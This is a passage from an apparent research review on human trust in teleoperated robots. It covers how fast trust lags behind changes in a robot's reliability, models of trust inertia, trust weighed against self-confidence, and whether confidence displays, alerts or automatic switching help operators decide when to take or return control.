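The method is still coarse. An unreliable stretch lasted about 169 seconds, long enough for only about seven answers. It can't reliably detect a lag of less than 25 seconds, and a 20-second difference between two operators may vanish or look like 25 seconds, depending on when the questions came. The answers also show the direction of a change but not its size, so an operator who has become slightly wary and one who has decided never to rely on the robot again both answer that their trust has fallen.

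In the 2013 experiment, operators answered questions about their trust repeatedly during each run. An early drop in reliability cut their trust more sharply during the run than a later drop did, and also slowed its recovery, but the post-run questionnaires masked this loss. In the 2012 experiment, operators rated their trust only after each run. According to Lewis and colleagues, those ratings, by contrast, fell most when the robot became unreliable in the middle or towards the end of a run.

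Yanco's slides attribute the masking to primacy-recency bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the beginning and end of an experience. Operators filled in the questionnaire after several minutes of good driving if the drop came early, but soon after the robot's mistakes if it came late.

But some of the early-drop effect may be arithmetic. Suppose a run has 20 answers, and the curve goes down one step whenever trust has fallen and up one step whenever it has risen. The robot is unreliable for seven answers, and the operator reports a fall at each of the first four. Adding up the height of the curve at every answer gives these areas:

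| | Early drop (answers 4 to 10) | Late drop (answers 14 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust never recovers | −62 | −22 |
| Trust recovers fully over the four answers after the drop | −28 | −22 |

Although the operator reacts to the drop in reliability in the same way every time, an early drop gets a worse score because trust can stay low for more of the run. A late drop leaves too little of the run to show how quickly trust would have recovered. To compare the drops fairly, researchers would have to look at the same number of answers after each one and let the run continue long enough after the last drop.

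Evidence from another setting supports the finding that early errors matter more. *A matter of consequences* reports two studies, one in which 154 people responded to an interactive storyboard and one in which six people met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust more when the robot made them at the beginning, and when their consequences were severe. The researchers who ran the hallway experiments recommend ensuring that an operator's first experience of a robot is stable, if necessary through a short controlled session.

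### Part of the lag is missing evidence

Without a display, an operator can't respond to a drop in reliability until the robot gets something wrong. The hallway robot passed a box about every 22 seconds. If it misread half the barcodes on an unreliable stretch, its first mistake would come at the second box on average, roughly 44 seconds after the last box before that stretch. Trust that stayed high for those 44 seconds would lag behind reliability through no fault of the operator.

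One mistake may not settle the matter either. Imagine an operator who thinks it equally likely that the robot's reliability has dropped or stayed the same, and who wants odds of 20 to 1 before concluding that it has dropped. How long that takes depends on the size of the drop:

- From 99 to 50 percent: a mistake is 50 times as likely at the lower level, so the operator needs about two boxes on average.
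- From 90 to 70 percent: a mistake is only three times as likely, and every correct turn is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The operator needs about 20 boxes, or more than seven minutes.

The second operator would still be undecided when the three-minute unreliable stretch ended. When the drop in reliability is small, careful reasoning therefore produces a long lag, which only extra information could shorten.

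*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual reality study, found that people's observations of changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the underlying probabilities would predict. So a measured trust lag combines at least three delays: the wait for evidence, the time people take to recognise what it means, and any inertia, in the ordinary sense of reluctance to change their attitude once they have recognised it.

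### A simple model of trust inertia

The idea of trust inertia goes back to Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment. Participants completed 60 trials over three days, running two pumps and a heater either by hand or automatically, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as a function of the plant's output, whether a fault had occurred, and trust after the previous trial. The last of these gives trust its inertia, because trust carries over from one trial to the next.

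A stripped-down version shows what such inertia would do on the hallway course:

T(k+1) = T(k) + a(R(k) − T(k))

Here T(k) is the operator's trust at answer k and R(k) is the robot's reliability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant a is the share of the gap between trust and reliability that closes before the next answer. If a is 1, trust reaches R(k) by the next answer, and if a is 0, it never changes.

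If a is 0.2 and reliability falls from 1.0 to 0.4 for seven answers, the fraction of the gap between trust and reliability that remains after n answers is 0.8^n. The gap halves after ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1 answers, which takes about 78 seconds.

| Seconds since the drop | Reliability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 75 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 175 | Back to 1.0 | 0.53 |
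| 200 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| 225 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 350 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Trust is lowest just as the robot becomes reliable again. An operator who drove by hand whenever trust was below two thirds would switch to manual control 100 seconds into a 175-second period of low reliability and keep driving for 50 seconds after it ended.

The value of 0.2 is invented, and changing it would not fix all the differences between the model and real trust. Lewis and colleagues report that in Lee and Moray's experiment, when faults continued from trial to trial, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials. The model can reproduce that delay. But trust then gradually recovered even though the faults continued, whereas in the model it would keep falling towards the new, lower reliability. The operators may have learned to work around the faulty pump. Lewis and colleagues also describe research in which people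 who knew about faults in advance did not necessarily lose trust because of them. Trust may therefore depend on how well operators can predict a machine as well as on how often it works.

The model also treats a drop in the first minute exactly like one in the sixth, as long as trust starts from the same level. The 2013 findings suggest that an early drop is worse. A different rule would explain this. Suppose an operator's trust is simply the share of turns that the robot has got right so far. After n perfect turns, reliability falls to 0.4, and after m more turns trust is, on average,

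(n + 0.4m) / (n + m).

This reaches 0.7, halfway between 1.0 and 0.4, when m equals n. An operator who has seen five good turns reaches that point after five more turns, and one who has seen 50 needs another 50. Under this rule, trust lag grows with experience, so trust falls faster after an early drop in reliability than after a late one. A lag measured on newcomers in a short experiment could therefore be far too short for someone who has used the same robot for months.

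### Is trust harder to regain than to lose?

Many researchers report that people lose trust in a machine faster than they build it. Yang and colleagues tested this with 75 people, who tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, a person chose between two pictures, saw a computer aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 100. The average changes from one trial to the next were:

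| The person's own answers | Aid was right | Aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| Wrong both times | +1.6 | −4.2 |
| Changed to match the aid | +1.9 | −5.0 |

In each row, a failure by the aid lowered trust two and a half to just over three times as much as a success raised it. Yang and colleagues conclude that failures have the stronger effect, which is true on this scale.

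Failures may have changed trust more than successes because trust was already high and had further to fall than to rise, not because people are especially sensitive to failure. Suppose trust moves 6 percent of the way towards 100 after every success and 6 percent of the way towards 0 after every failure. At a trust of 70, about the average at the end of the experiment, a success adds 1.8 points and a failure takes away 4.2, which is close to the table. At a trust of 30, a success would change trust more than a failure under the same rule.

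This rule doesn't account for whether a wrong recommendation led to a wrong final answer. In the table, trust fell by 5.0 points when it did, but by 3.7 when the person ignored the recommendation and was right anyway, a significant difference. Operators who catch a misread barcode in time may similarly lose less trust than those who watch the robot drive past the wrong side of a box. If so, a confidence display that helps operators prevent the consequences of a mistake could also reduce the loss of trust, which would make trust follow reliability less closely.

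### Averages that hide different people

In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024, revised 2025), Chung and Yang looked for differences between people. In each of 100 trials, 130 participants kept a drifting circle centred on a screen while checking drone photographs for a human figure. A detector that was right 62 to 70 percent of the time announced either danger or all clear. After each trial, participants learned whether the detector had been right and then rated their trust.

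Chung and Yang fitted a more flexible version of the averaging rule to each person's ratings:

trust = (α + w × successes) / (α + w × successes + β + v × failures)

The constants α and β represent the person's experience with automation before the experiment, and w and v are the weights the person gives to each success and failure of the detector. They then sorted participants by their average trust and by how well the formula predicted it:

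| Type | People | Weight of a success (w) | Weight of a failure (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers, whose trust follows the formula | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers, whose trust is always low | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators, whose trust swings widely | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

Across all participants, failures seem to weigh about one and a half times as much as successes, but nearly all of that difference comes from the disbelievers. The largest group gave successes slightly more weight than failures, so their trust would fall more after a failure than it would rise after a success only because it was already above 50 percent. The disbelievers' weights need some caution because the researchers sorted people partly by average trust. If someone barely trusts a detector that is right two thirds of the time, the formula can hardly describe them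 without giving failures a large weight.

These types make any average trust lag hard to interpret. If the types occurred in the same proportions, the 12 people who drove the hallway robot without a display would have included two or three disbelievers, whose trust can't fall much, and one oscillator, whose trust changes in ways that reliability doesn't explain. Designers can't easily identify these people beforehand. Chung and Yang predicted people's types from seven personal characteristics, including neuroticism and extraversion, with 70 percent accuracy, but always guessing the most common type would also have been right for 70 percent of their participants.

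The estimates of inertia also differ widely between tasks. In the picture experiment, a single failure lowered trust by about 4 points out of 100. With the average values for Chung and Yang's largest group, ten failures in a row would lower it by only about 3 points, from 64 to 61. The second figure is rough because it uses constants averaged across people, but the gap is too wide to assume that a lag measured in one task applies to another. In both experiments, each person's aid also had the same reliability throughout, so the experiments measured how people respond to single outcomes but did not test what happens when reliability changes.

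### When an unreliable machine gets better

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), changed an aid's reliability gradually. Participants judged whether a picture made of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, had more blue or more orange. The aid gave its recommendation first, and then the picture appeared for 1.2 seconds. Participants completed six blocks of 50 trials and rated their trust every ten trials. For 53 people, the aid started at 50 percent reliability, no better than chance, and improved by 10 percentage points a block until it was perfect. For 45 others, it started perfect and declined to 50 percent.

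When the aid deteriorated, trust rose a little at first and then declined after a delay, which is consistent with inertia. When the aid improved, trust also fell, and it did not rise even in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes. Neither the lag model nor the averaging rule can produce that result, because in both, a run of perfect performance always raises trust that is below its maximum. This is much better evidence of a real asymmetry than a comparison of single successes and failures.

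In a second experiment, with another 49 people, the aid started at 70 percent reliability and reached 100 percent in the fourth block. This time trust rose over the first four blocks before levelling off. So trust can rise as an aid improves if the aid is reasonably good to begin with. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people whose aid started at 50 percent, no better than chance, may have given up on it. However, the researchers recruited the 70 percent group separately, and its trust in the first block was lower than the 50 percent group's even though its aid was more reliable, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

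The participants also never learned whether they or the aid had been right. They could judge the aid only by their own impression of a picture that was almost evenly split. People in the improving group may not have noticed the improvement, in which case their trust stayed low more because they lacked evidence than because they held the earlier errors against the aid. Their answers did become more accurate as the aid improved, so they must have followed its advice at least some of the time. An operator steering a robot down a hallway can plainly see a wrong turn, so the experiment is a better guide to faults that are hard to see on a screen, such as an error in the robot's estimate of its own position, and to what happens after such a fault clears up.

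Trust recovered quickly where people could see the outcome clearly. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The confidence rating, counted as negative for bets on the coin, gives a score from −5 to 5 for how reliable they thought the robot was. The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure that the robot immediately corrected, and the next two showed successes.

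The score fell by an average of 3.4 points after the arm failed to grip the bottle and by 2.5 after it froze. If the robot then succeeded in the same video, the score ended slightly above where it had started, and the increase did not differ significantly from the increase after an ordinary success. However, the comparison was imprecise because each condition had about 30 people. The average increase was 0.2 when the robot first failed to grip the bottle and 1.3 when it succeeded at once, and the true difference could well be more than 2 points.

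After the two further successes, 95 percent of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. The people whose first video had shown only a failure still scored 0.7 points lower than the rest (3.9 against 4.6). They had also seen one success fewer than everyone else, so the experiment doesn't separate the lasting effect of the failure on trust from the effect of the missing success.

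Some failures hardly lowered the score. When the arm smoothly put a reusable flask in the bin and left the bottle on the table, the average score did not fall, partly because 42 percent of those viewers counted it as a success. The evidence that the type of failure matters was weak after correction for multiple tests. If it does matter, a robot that drives smoothly past the wrong side of a box may lose less trust than one that gets stuck against it, although the wrong turn might be the more serious error.

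The two sets of results would be consistent if it helps trust recover when people can see that the machine is working again and haven't first had a long bad experience with it. The bettors met both conditions, and the people whose aid started at 50 percent met neither. The hallway operators were in between. They could see the robot's turns, but an unreliable stretch lasted nearly three minutes, and anyone who had taken over was no longer watching the robot drive itself.

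### How quickly people report a change

When people can choose when to report their trust, the timing of their reports gives some idea of how fast they react. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students a slider for reporting their trust at any time. The students told a simulated robot arm on the International Space Station where to put coloured blocks. In each of ten rounds, the arm placed four blocks using either Gamma, a program that always placed them correctly, or Echo, a program that put half of them in the wrong place.

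The students adjusted the slider during only 556 of 2,061 placements, usually after waiting to see the outcome. According to the researchers' statistical model, students became about seven times as likely to move the slider at any given moment once the arm had put the block down, and about ten times as likely on the last block of a round. Most adjustments followed within seconds. So once people have clear evidence, they can report a change of trust in much less than the 25 seconds between questions on the hallway course.

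The students made most of the adjustments to their trust ratings on the last block of a round, when they had no new task to attend to. Some were probably reporting a change they had felt earlier. Voluntary ratings avoid interrupting people, but they record when people answered, which may not be when their trust changed.

Losses and gains in trust were about equal. On a 100-point scale, students lowered the slider by an average of 14.7 points with Echo and raised it by 16.3 with Gamma. But Echo placed half its blocks correctly, and its average includes adjustments after those placements, so a mistake probably lowered the slider by more than 14.7 points. Both averages also omit placements after which a student's trust changed too little for them to move the slider.

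### With and without a live display

None of these studies measured trust lag both with and without a live confidence display. The 2013 hallway experiment came closest, because operators reported their trust throughout each run and some of them had the display. It reported no difference in trust, but it compared only overall levels, which are little evidence about lag.

In the lag model, if reliability drops by 0.6 for seven answers, its total shortfall is 0.6 × 7, or 4.2. Trust has the same total shortfall whether a is 0.2 or 0.8, provided the run is long enough for trust to recover. An operator whose trust responds slowly loses less of it during the drop but regains it more slowly afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly. Two groups could therefore have equal areas under their trust curves even if the display had made one group's trust respond several times faster.

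The other experiments with confidence information provide even less evidence about the lag. Wolff, for example, compared levels of trust with and without the information, but not how quickly trust changed. Dekarske and colleagues' screen always named the program in control, which works rather like a perfect reliability display for anyone who has learned what the names mean. But every student saw the name, so the experiment had no condition without it for comparison.

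To measure how a confidence display affects lag, researchers would have to compare the timing of the trust and reliability curves. In 2013, Kaniarasu and colleagues proposed measures of how well the two align. One simple approach would be to shift each operator's trust curve back in time until it best matches the reliability curve, and record the size of the shift. Lewis and colleagues describe a mathematical model of reliance with separate parameters for inertia and for the information that reaches the operator. Fitting such a model to runs with and without a display could show which of the two the display changes.

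An accurate display should shorten the lag because operators no longer have to wait for the robot's first mistake. That wait averaged 44 seconds in the example of a robot that misreads every other barcode. When reliability drops from 90 to 70 percent, the display could save several minutes. It could help even more when reliability recovers, since recovery is hard to notice while driving by hand. But the time saved in the barcode example covers only one or two answers about trust at 25-second intervals, so a comparison of 12 people with 16 could easily miss the effect. Asking about trust after every box, and asking how much it had changed, would make the effect easier to detect.

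## Do operators switch modes because their trust has changed?

Changes in trust probably account for some mode switches, but other causes seem to matter more in the robot experiments. In a simulated processing plant, trust and self-confidence together predicted how much people used automation. But on the hallway course with a real robot, the groups of operators that chose modes better than others sometimes trusted the robot more, sometimes less and sometimes about the same. This evidence is indirect because none of the experiments compared the timing of individual switches with the timing of changes in trust.

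### Trust weighed against self-confidence

In the standard account, a robot's reliability changes how much operators trust it, and that trust changes how much they rely on it. But Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for people to understand the machine completely. An operator who can see exactly what the robot is about to do therefore needs trust less.

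Unlike trust in the robot, an operator's self-confidence (here, their belief that they can do the task well by hand) makes them more likely to choose manual control. Two operators who trust a robot equally may therefore choose different modes because one is, or believes they are, the better driver.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested this with the simulated pasteurisation plant described earlier. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Lee and Moray published the resulting model in 1994. In simplified notation, it is

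U(t) = φU(t − 1) + A(T(t) − S(t)) + B + random variation.

U is the percentage of time the operator uses automatic control in trial t, T is trust, and S is self-confidence. B is the operator's leaning towards automatic or manual control, and φ measures habit, or how much use in one trial carries over to the next.

Suppose φ is 0.6, A is 4 and B is 20, and an operator rates trust at 7 and self-confidence at 5. Use then settles at 70 percent. If trust falls to 4, use drops to 58 percent in the next trial, 51 percent in the one after, and eventually 40 percent. Habit therefore adds a delay on top of any lag in trust. A three-point rise in self-confidence would have the same effect as the fall in trust.

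The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers, and Lee replicated the result with different faults. Those percentages overstate the influence of trust, because they also reflect habit and personal preference. If someone always used the automatic controllers, the model would predict that person's behaviour very well, however much their trust changed.

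More recent work supports the comparison, with exceptions. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation while managing a warehouse or identifying hostile ships. They used it more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. In the third experiment, how hard people found the task also affected their use of automation.

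Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, used data from 340 people playing a game with automated assistance. Their model puts a player in one of four states, which combine high or low trust with high or low self-confidence, and estimates the probability of moving between states after each trial. Trust and self-confidence can affect each other as well as reliance. Williams and colleagues found that the difference between the two doesn't always explain reliance. They also cite earlier work in which people relied on a system they trusted less than themselves, and in which operators with high trust and high self-confidence preferred more automation.

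The four states can't be observed directly, so the model infers them partly from players' behaviour. Because the model already assumes that trust and reliance are linked, the study doesn't test whether trust causes reliance, whatever its sample size.

A confidence display gives operators information about the robot but not about their own driving, so it can't correct those who overrate their skill. Designers could address this by adding feedback on operators' own errors. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how performance feedback affects trust and self-confidence when the automation's reliability changes.

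### Better choices with more trust, or with less

The team that ran the hallway experiments combined its results in a regression model called HARRT, short for human and autonomous remote robot teleoperation. Yanco and colleagues report that trust and control allocation had no direct correlation. Three of their comparisons illustrate this:

| Group of operators | Trust | Mode switches | Control allocation | Workload |
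|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the confidence display | No difference | More | Better | Higher |
| With reduced situation awareness | Higher | More | Better | Higher |
| Familiar with robots | Lower | Fewer | Better | Higher |

The researchers altered the interface to reduce operators' situation awareness, which is their understanding of where the robot is and what is happening around it. These operators took longer to finish than the comparison group and had a stronger preference for the fully autonomous mode. They also trusted the robot more but rated its performance lower, even though its performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

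Yanco and colleagues suspect that the poorer view made driving by hand so difficult that operators had to rely on autonomy, and that their trust rose because they relied on it. This reverses the standard account, in which trust leads to reliance. It also explains how operators could allocate control better without any improvement in their judgement, because leaving the robot in autonomous mode was the right choice most of the time.

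The familiarity result comes from an experiment with several sessions per person. Participants who were already familiar with robots trusted this one less and felt that more was at risk. They may have supervised it more closely, which would explain their higher workload and better choices, but they performed no better overall. The researchers could not randomly assign familiarity, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

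These results don't rule out trust as a cause of switching, because a score for good allocation is different from the amount of autonomy an operator uses. Consider three invented operators who choose modes purely by trust, using the autonomous mode whenever their trust is above 5 out of 10. The robot is reliable for two thirds of the run:

| Trust during the run | Average trust | Share of run in the better mode |
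|---|---|---|
| 9 throughout | 9 | 67% |
| 2 throughout | 2 | 33% |
| 9 while the robot is reliable, 2 while it is not | 6.7 | 100% |

The operator with the highest average trust allocates control less well than the one whose trust rises and falls with the robot's performance. In a group of only these two kinds of operator, higher trust would go with worse allocation, even though trust determined every switch. The lack of a correlation between trust and allocation quality is therefore weak evidence against the standard account.

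The 2012 experiment with spoken warnings allows a more direct comparison, because Kaniarasu and colleagues measured the percentage of time spent in full autonomy. Among people who switched modes after a warning, those who had received more warnings trusted the robot less (r = −0.40) but used full autonomy more (r = 0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people can't tell its mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of driving.

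A simpler explanation is that heavy use of autonomy led to the loss of trust. The robot could take its scripted wrong turns only if the operator let it drive, so operators who used more autonomy heard more warnings. If the robot misread every other barcode, an operator who left it alone for six unreliable boxes would hear roughly three warnings, while one who took over after two boxes would hear one. The first operator would have more reason to report low trust afterwards.

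The two correlations also don't determine how trust was related to autonomy use. Given those two, the third could be anywhere from almost −1 to 0.66, so people who trusted the robot less could still have used autonomy less.

In a 2012 regression, Desai and colleagues found that trust was related more to operators' own actions than to the robot's performance. This result also leaves the direction of causation open. Operators may have taken over because they distrusted the robot, or they may have looked back on a run with many takeovers and concluded that they must have distrusted it.

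### A weak link outside robotics too

Yanco and colleagues call the missing correlation a primary difference between robots and other automation, for which they say researchers always find a correlation. Patton's review of the wider literature contradicts this. Across studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, the average correlation was only 0.15, so trust explained about 2 percent of the variation in dependence. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a sample of only six people.

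In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, the published version of the review, Patton and Wickens (2024) also found that when researchers made automation more reliable, people's trust ratings rose twice as fast as their dependence on it.

However, these correlations compare different people, whereas the standard account concerns changes within one person. Here are two invented operators before and after a fault:

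| | Trust before | Trust after | Autonomy use before | Autonomy use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 8 | 6 | 50% | 30% |
| Operator B | 4 | 2 | 80% | 60% |

Operators A and B both lose two points of trust and use autonomy less, as the standard account predicts. But A trusts the robot more than B does and uses autonomy less, perhaps because A is a confident driver. Comparing the two operators would therefore suggest that trust reduces reliance.

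Something like this may have happened in the pasteurisation experiments. Patton lists three correlations between trust and automation use from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with 18 people, and all three are slightly negative. The later model used data from each person over time and accounted for self-confidence and personal leanings, so it was more likely to reveal a link.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested the same 17 US Army aviators across several trials. They managed four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation, which was 70 percent reliable in some trials and 90 percent in others. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how long they used it. The change in reliability had no significant effect on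 use either.

The kind of task mattered much more. Across 68 trials, four per aviator, aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept an on-screen prompt to switch automation on when their workload was higher.

Ranes and colleagues describe a gap between aviators' trust and their behaviour, but part of it may come from how they measured trust. For each five-minute trial, aviators filled in one trust questionnaire covering all four tasks. If an aviator trusted the automation with tracking but not with communications, a single score would not show the difference.

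Trust may show more clearly in how closely people watch automation than in whether they use it. In Patton's review, people with more trust looked at the automation less, with an average correlation of −0.31 in the studies that tracked eye movements. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. A robot operator who loses some trust may therefore watch the robot more closely without switching modes.

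### Three explanations for the weak link

Each explanation leads to a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Operators treat the display as an instruction | They switch soon after it changes, even if their trust in the robot stays the same, and they also follow a wrong display |
| A demanding second task forces operators to rely on autonomy | Trust predicts mode choice when they have attention to spare, but not when they are busy |
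| The experiments had too few people | Larger experiments find the link consistently |

In the grid experiment, people tended to follow the robot's reports even when the reports were random, which supports the idea that people treat confidence information as an instruction. This idea would also explain why the 2013 display was associated with better allocation but no change in trust, since an operator can obey a red light without forming a new opinion of the robot. But it can't be the whole explanation, because neither the aviators nor the operators who heard the spoken warnings had a confidence display. Wolff's experiment doesn't help answer the question, because neither trust nor reliance changed significantly in it.

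Yanco and colleagues designed the hallway course so that people had to rely on autonomy. They acknowledge that this made the effects of lower trust harder to see, and expect that a loss of trust would also affect control allocation in more balanced work. Their finding of no correlation may therefore not apply to an operator with one robot, a clear picture and nothing else to do.

The evidence on workload is mixed, though. When the team made driving easier, operators allocated control better, apparently because they could watch the robot more closely, but their trust stayed the same. Patton reviewed three studies that varied workload, of which one found higher trust under a heavier load, one found no change and one found lower trust. None reported enough detail to show whether the link between trust and reliance weakened as people got busier.

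Small samples could easily miss a modest link. If the true correlation were 0.15, an experiment with 28 people would have only about a 12 percent chance of detecting it, and researchers would need about 350 people for an 80 percent chance. With 28 people, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 would be 78 percent. In the largest sample in Patton's table, of 360 people, the correlation between trust and reliance was 0.30 when the degree of automation was lower and 0.09 when it was higher. This suggests that trust affects reliance, but too weakly for a designer to predict one from the other.

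These explanations can all be partly right. To separate them, researchers could have every operator complete runs with and without a display, and with a light and a heavy second task. They could ask about trust shortly before each scripted drop in reliability and again after it. If changes in trust cause switching, trust should fall before operators take over, and the operators whose trust falls most should take over soonest.

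### When an explanation keeps trust steady

Even a modest influence of trust on reliance matters if an interface keeps trust high when it should fall. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people went on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot that led the way to a supply drop. In a training mission, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, as planned. In the main mission, it suddenly left the route. Half the participants heard no explanation, while the others heard that the river had dried up and that the robot had found a faster way.

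Trust fell after the silent detour but stayed steady after the explained one, leaving the groups 1.2 points apart on a seven-point scale. Participants then learned either that the team had arrived two minutes early or that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. Trust was 1.6 points higher after success than after failure, a difference that was about the same with and without an explanation. The explanation did not raise workload.

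Whether the steadier trust was well calibrated depends on how well an explanation predicts the robot's success. If a robot succeeds on 90 percent of the detours it can explain and 50 percent of those it can't, operators should trust it more when they hear an explanation. If it succeeds on 70 percent either way, an explanation shouldn't change their trust.

In the experiment, the detour failed for about half the participants in each group, so the explanation didn't predict success. The 1.2-point gap means at least one group had the wrong level of trust. People who saw the detour without an explanation may have trusted the robot too little, because leaving a planned route can be sensible. People who heard the explanation and then hit quicksand had trusted a statement that turned out to be wrong. They couldn't have known this at the time, and the robot didn't indicate how sure it was.

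Some of the extra trust was reasonable whatever the outcome, because a robot that announces a change of plan is easier to work with. Kox and colleagues measured how able, well-meaning and honest the robot seemed, and the explanation improved ratings of its ability and honesty. But only the robot's ability to complete the route bears on whether the operator should take over, and the explanation was no evidence of that. Adding a confidence level, such as a 60 percent chance that the riverbed is dry, would give operators a reason to keep their trust on some detours and lower it on others. Participants in this study followed the robot rather than driving it, so the results don't show whether steadier trust would delay a takeover.

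### Failing to hand control back

An operator who takes over at the right moment can still lose much of the benefit by driving for too long. A loss of trust may be harder to correct during this time, because the operator no longer sees how well the robot drives itself. *Most people don't trust automation*, an article by one of the researchers who studied a steadily improving aid, offers a similar explanation for why trust in the aid never recovered. People who have learned that a machine is faulty may see no reason to try it again, so they can't discover that it now works.

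A confidence display could supply that reason, but only if it keeps assessing the robot's autonomy while the operator drives. During manual driving, the speed and progress measures in Ramesh and colleagues' robot health mostly reflect the operator's skill. Laser noise and localisation error would still help assess the autonomy, and so would a forecast of how the robot would handle the next stretch by itself.

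Another approach is for the system to ask the operator to delegate to it again. *Will you let me try once more?* (Pournasir, 2023), a University of New Brunswick master's thesis, had people operate a wheeled Jackal robot while handling two tasks, one of which they could sometimes delegate. The software first gave them reason to trust it, then performed badly, then asked to be given tasks again. Some people communicated with it through an animated character that used human-like language, and others through a conventional text terminal.

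Participants saw the version with the character as more capable. Pournasir suggests that this could lead people to trust the system more, but people can see a system as capable without handing it a task. The character also did not improve the robot's actual abilities. If it persuades operators to hand control back, that solves a real problem when the robot has recovered but would produce misuse when the robot is still failing.

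Robots sometimes reject an operator's offer to hand back control. In *The Role of Rejection within the Trust Calibration Process*, Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn had 11 people in Australia alternate between supervising a simulated vehicle and driving it remotely. An experimenter secretly played the robot. The route had 12 difficult spots where the vehicle veered off course or stopped, and participants drove it past the obstacle before offering control back. The robot rejected the offer if they made it too early, for example before the vehicle was clear of the obstacle.

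In interviews afterwards, participants said they took over mainly because of the vehicle's speed and the severity of the obstruction. Before handing control back, they looked for a straight road and considered which earlier offers the robot had rejected. Those who had many offers rejected early on spent longer driving by hand and, late in the mission, were still unsure what the robot could manage. Most wanted the screen to show why the robot had rejected an offer.

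These accounts suggest that trust may matter more when operators hand control back to the robot than when they take it. An operator deciding whether to take over can often see that something is wrong, but one deciding whether to hand control back has to predict how the robot will drive, with little recent evidence. This is only a hypothesis, because the accounts come from 11 people who explained their switches afterwards. Researchers could test it by analysing switches in each direction separately, including those already recorded on the hallway course.

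## Is a constant display better than an alert or a robot that switches by itself?

No experiment described here compares a constant display, an alert and automatic switching driven by the same confidence signal. Separate studies suggest that accurate alerts save attention, but that operators respond slowly once many alerts are false. Automatic switching was associated with faster runs in a simulator, but with a real robot it led to conflicts over control.

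All three options can use the same confidence value. If a robot's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.4 as it drives into dust, a constant display shows the whole decline, an alert might sound when the value drops below 0.5, and an automatic switcher might change the mode then. With a constant display, the operator has to notice the change and decide what to do. With an alert, the operator only has to decide, and with an automatic switcher, the operator doesn't have to do either.

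### The cost of watching

A constant display helps only when the operator looks at it. If each glance takes half a second, an operator who looks every 10 seconds spends 5 percent of the time on the display and notices a sudden change about 5 seconds late on average. To cut that delay to 1 second, the operator would have to look every 2 seconds, which would take 25 percent of the time.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker to measure this effect. Their 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched its camera picture for targets and monitored gauges showing the health of its systems. One group had only the gauges. The others also heard alerts, which were either perfect or 60 percent reliable. The unreliable alerts mostly gave false alarms in one group and mostly missed problems in another.

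| | Gauges only | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time spent looking at the camera picture | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Failures caught while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

The first two rows come from quiet periods. Pilots with only the gauges spent 13 percent of their time on them, close to the 12 percent that drivers spent on the heartbeat display. Pilots who also had perfect alerts spent less than half as much time on the gauges and used the difference to watch the camera picture.

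When pilots without alerts were busy inspecting a target, they took 19 seconds to look at the gauges after a failure. In that time, the hallway robot would cover about 2.3 metres, most of the distance to the next box. A coloured confidence bar is easier to read than a set of moving gauges, but that doesn't help an operator who is too busy to look at it.

In return for this attention, a constant display shows changes that a single alert leaves out, such as a gradual decline or a recovery.

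### Why rare faults make alerts unreliable

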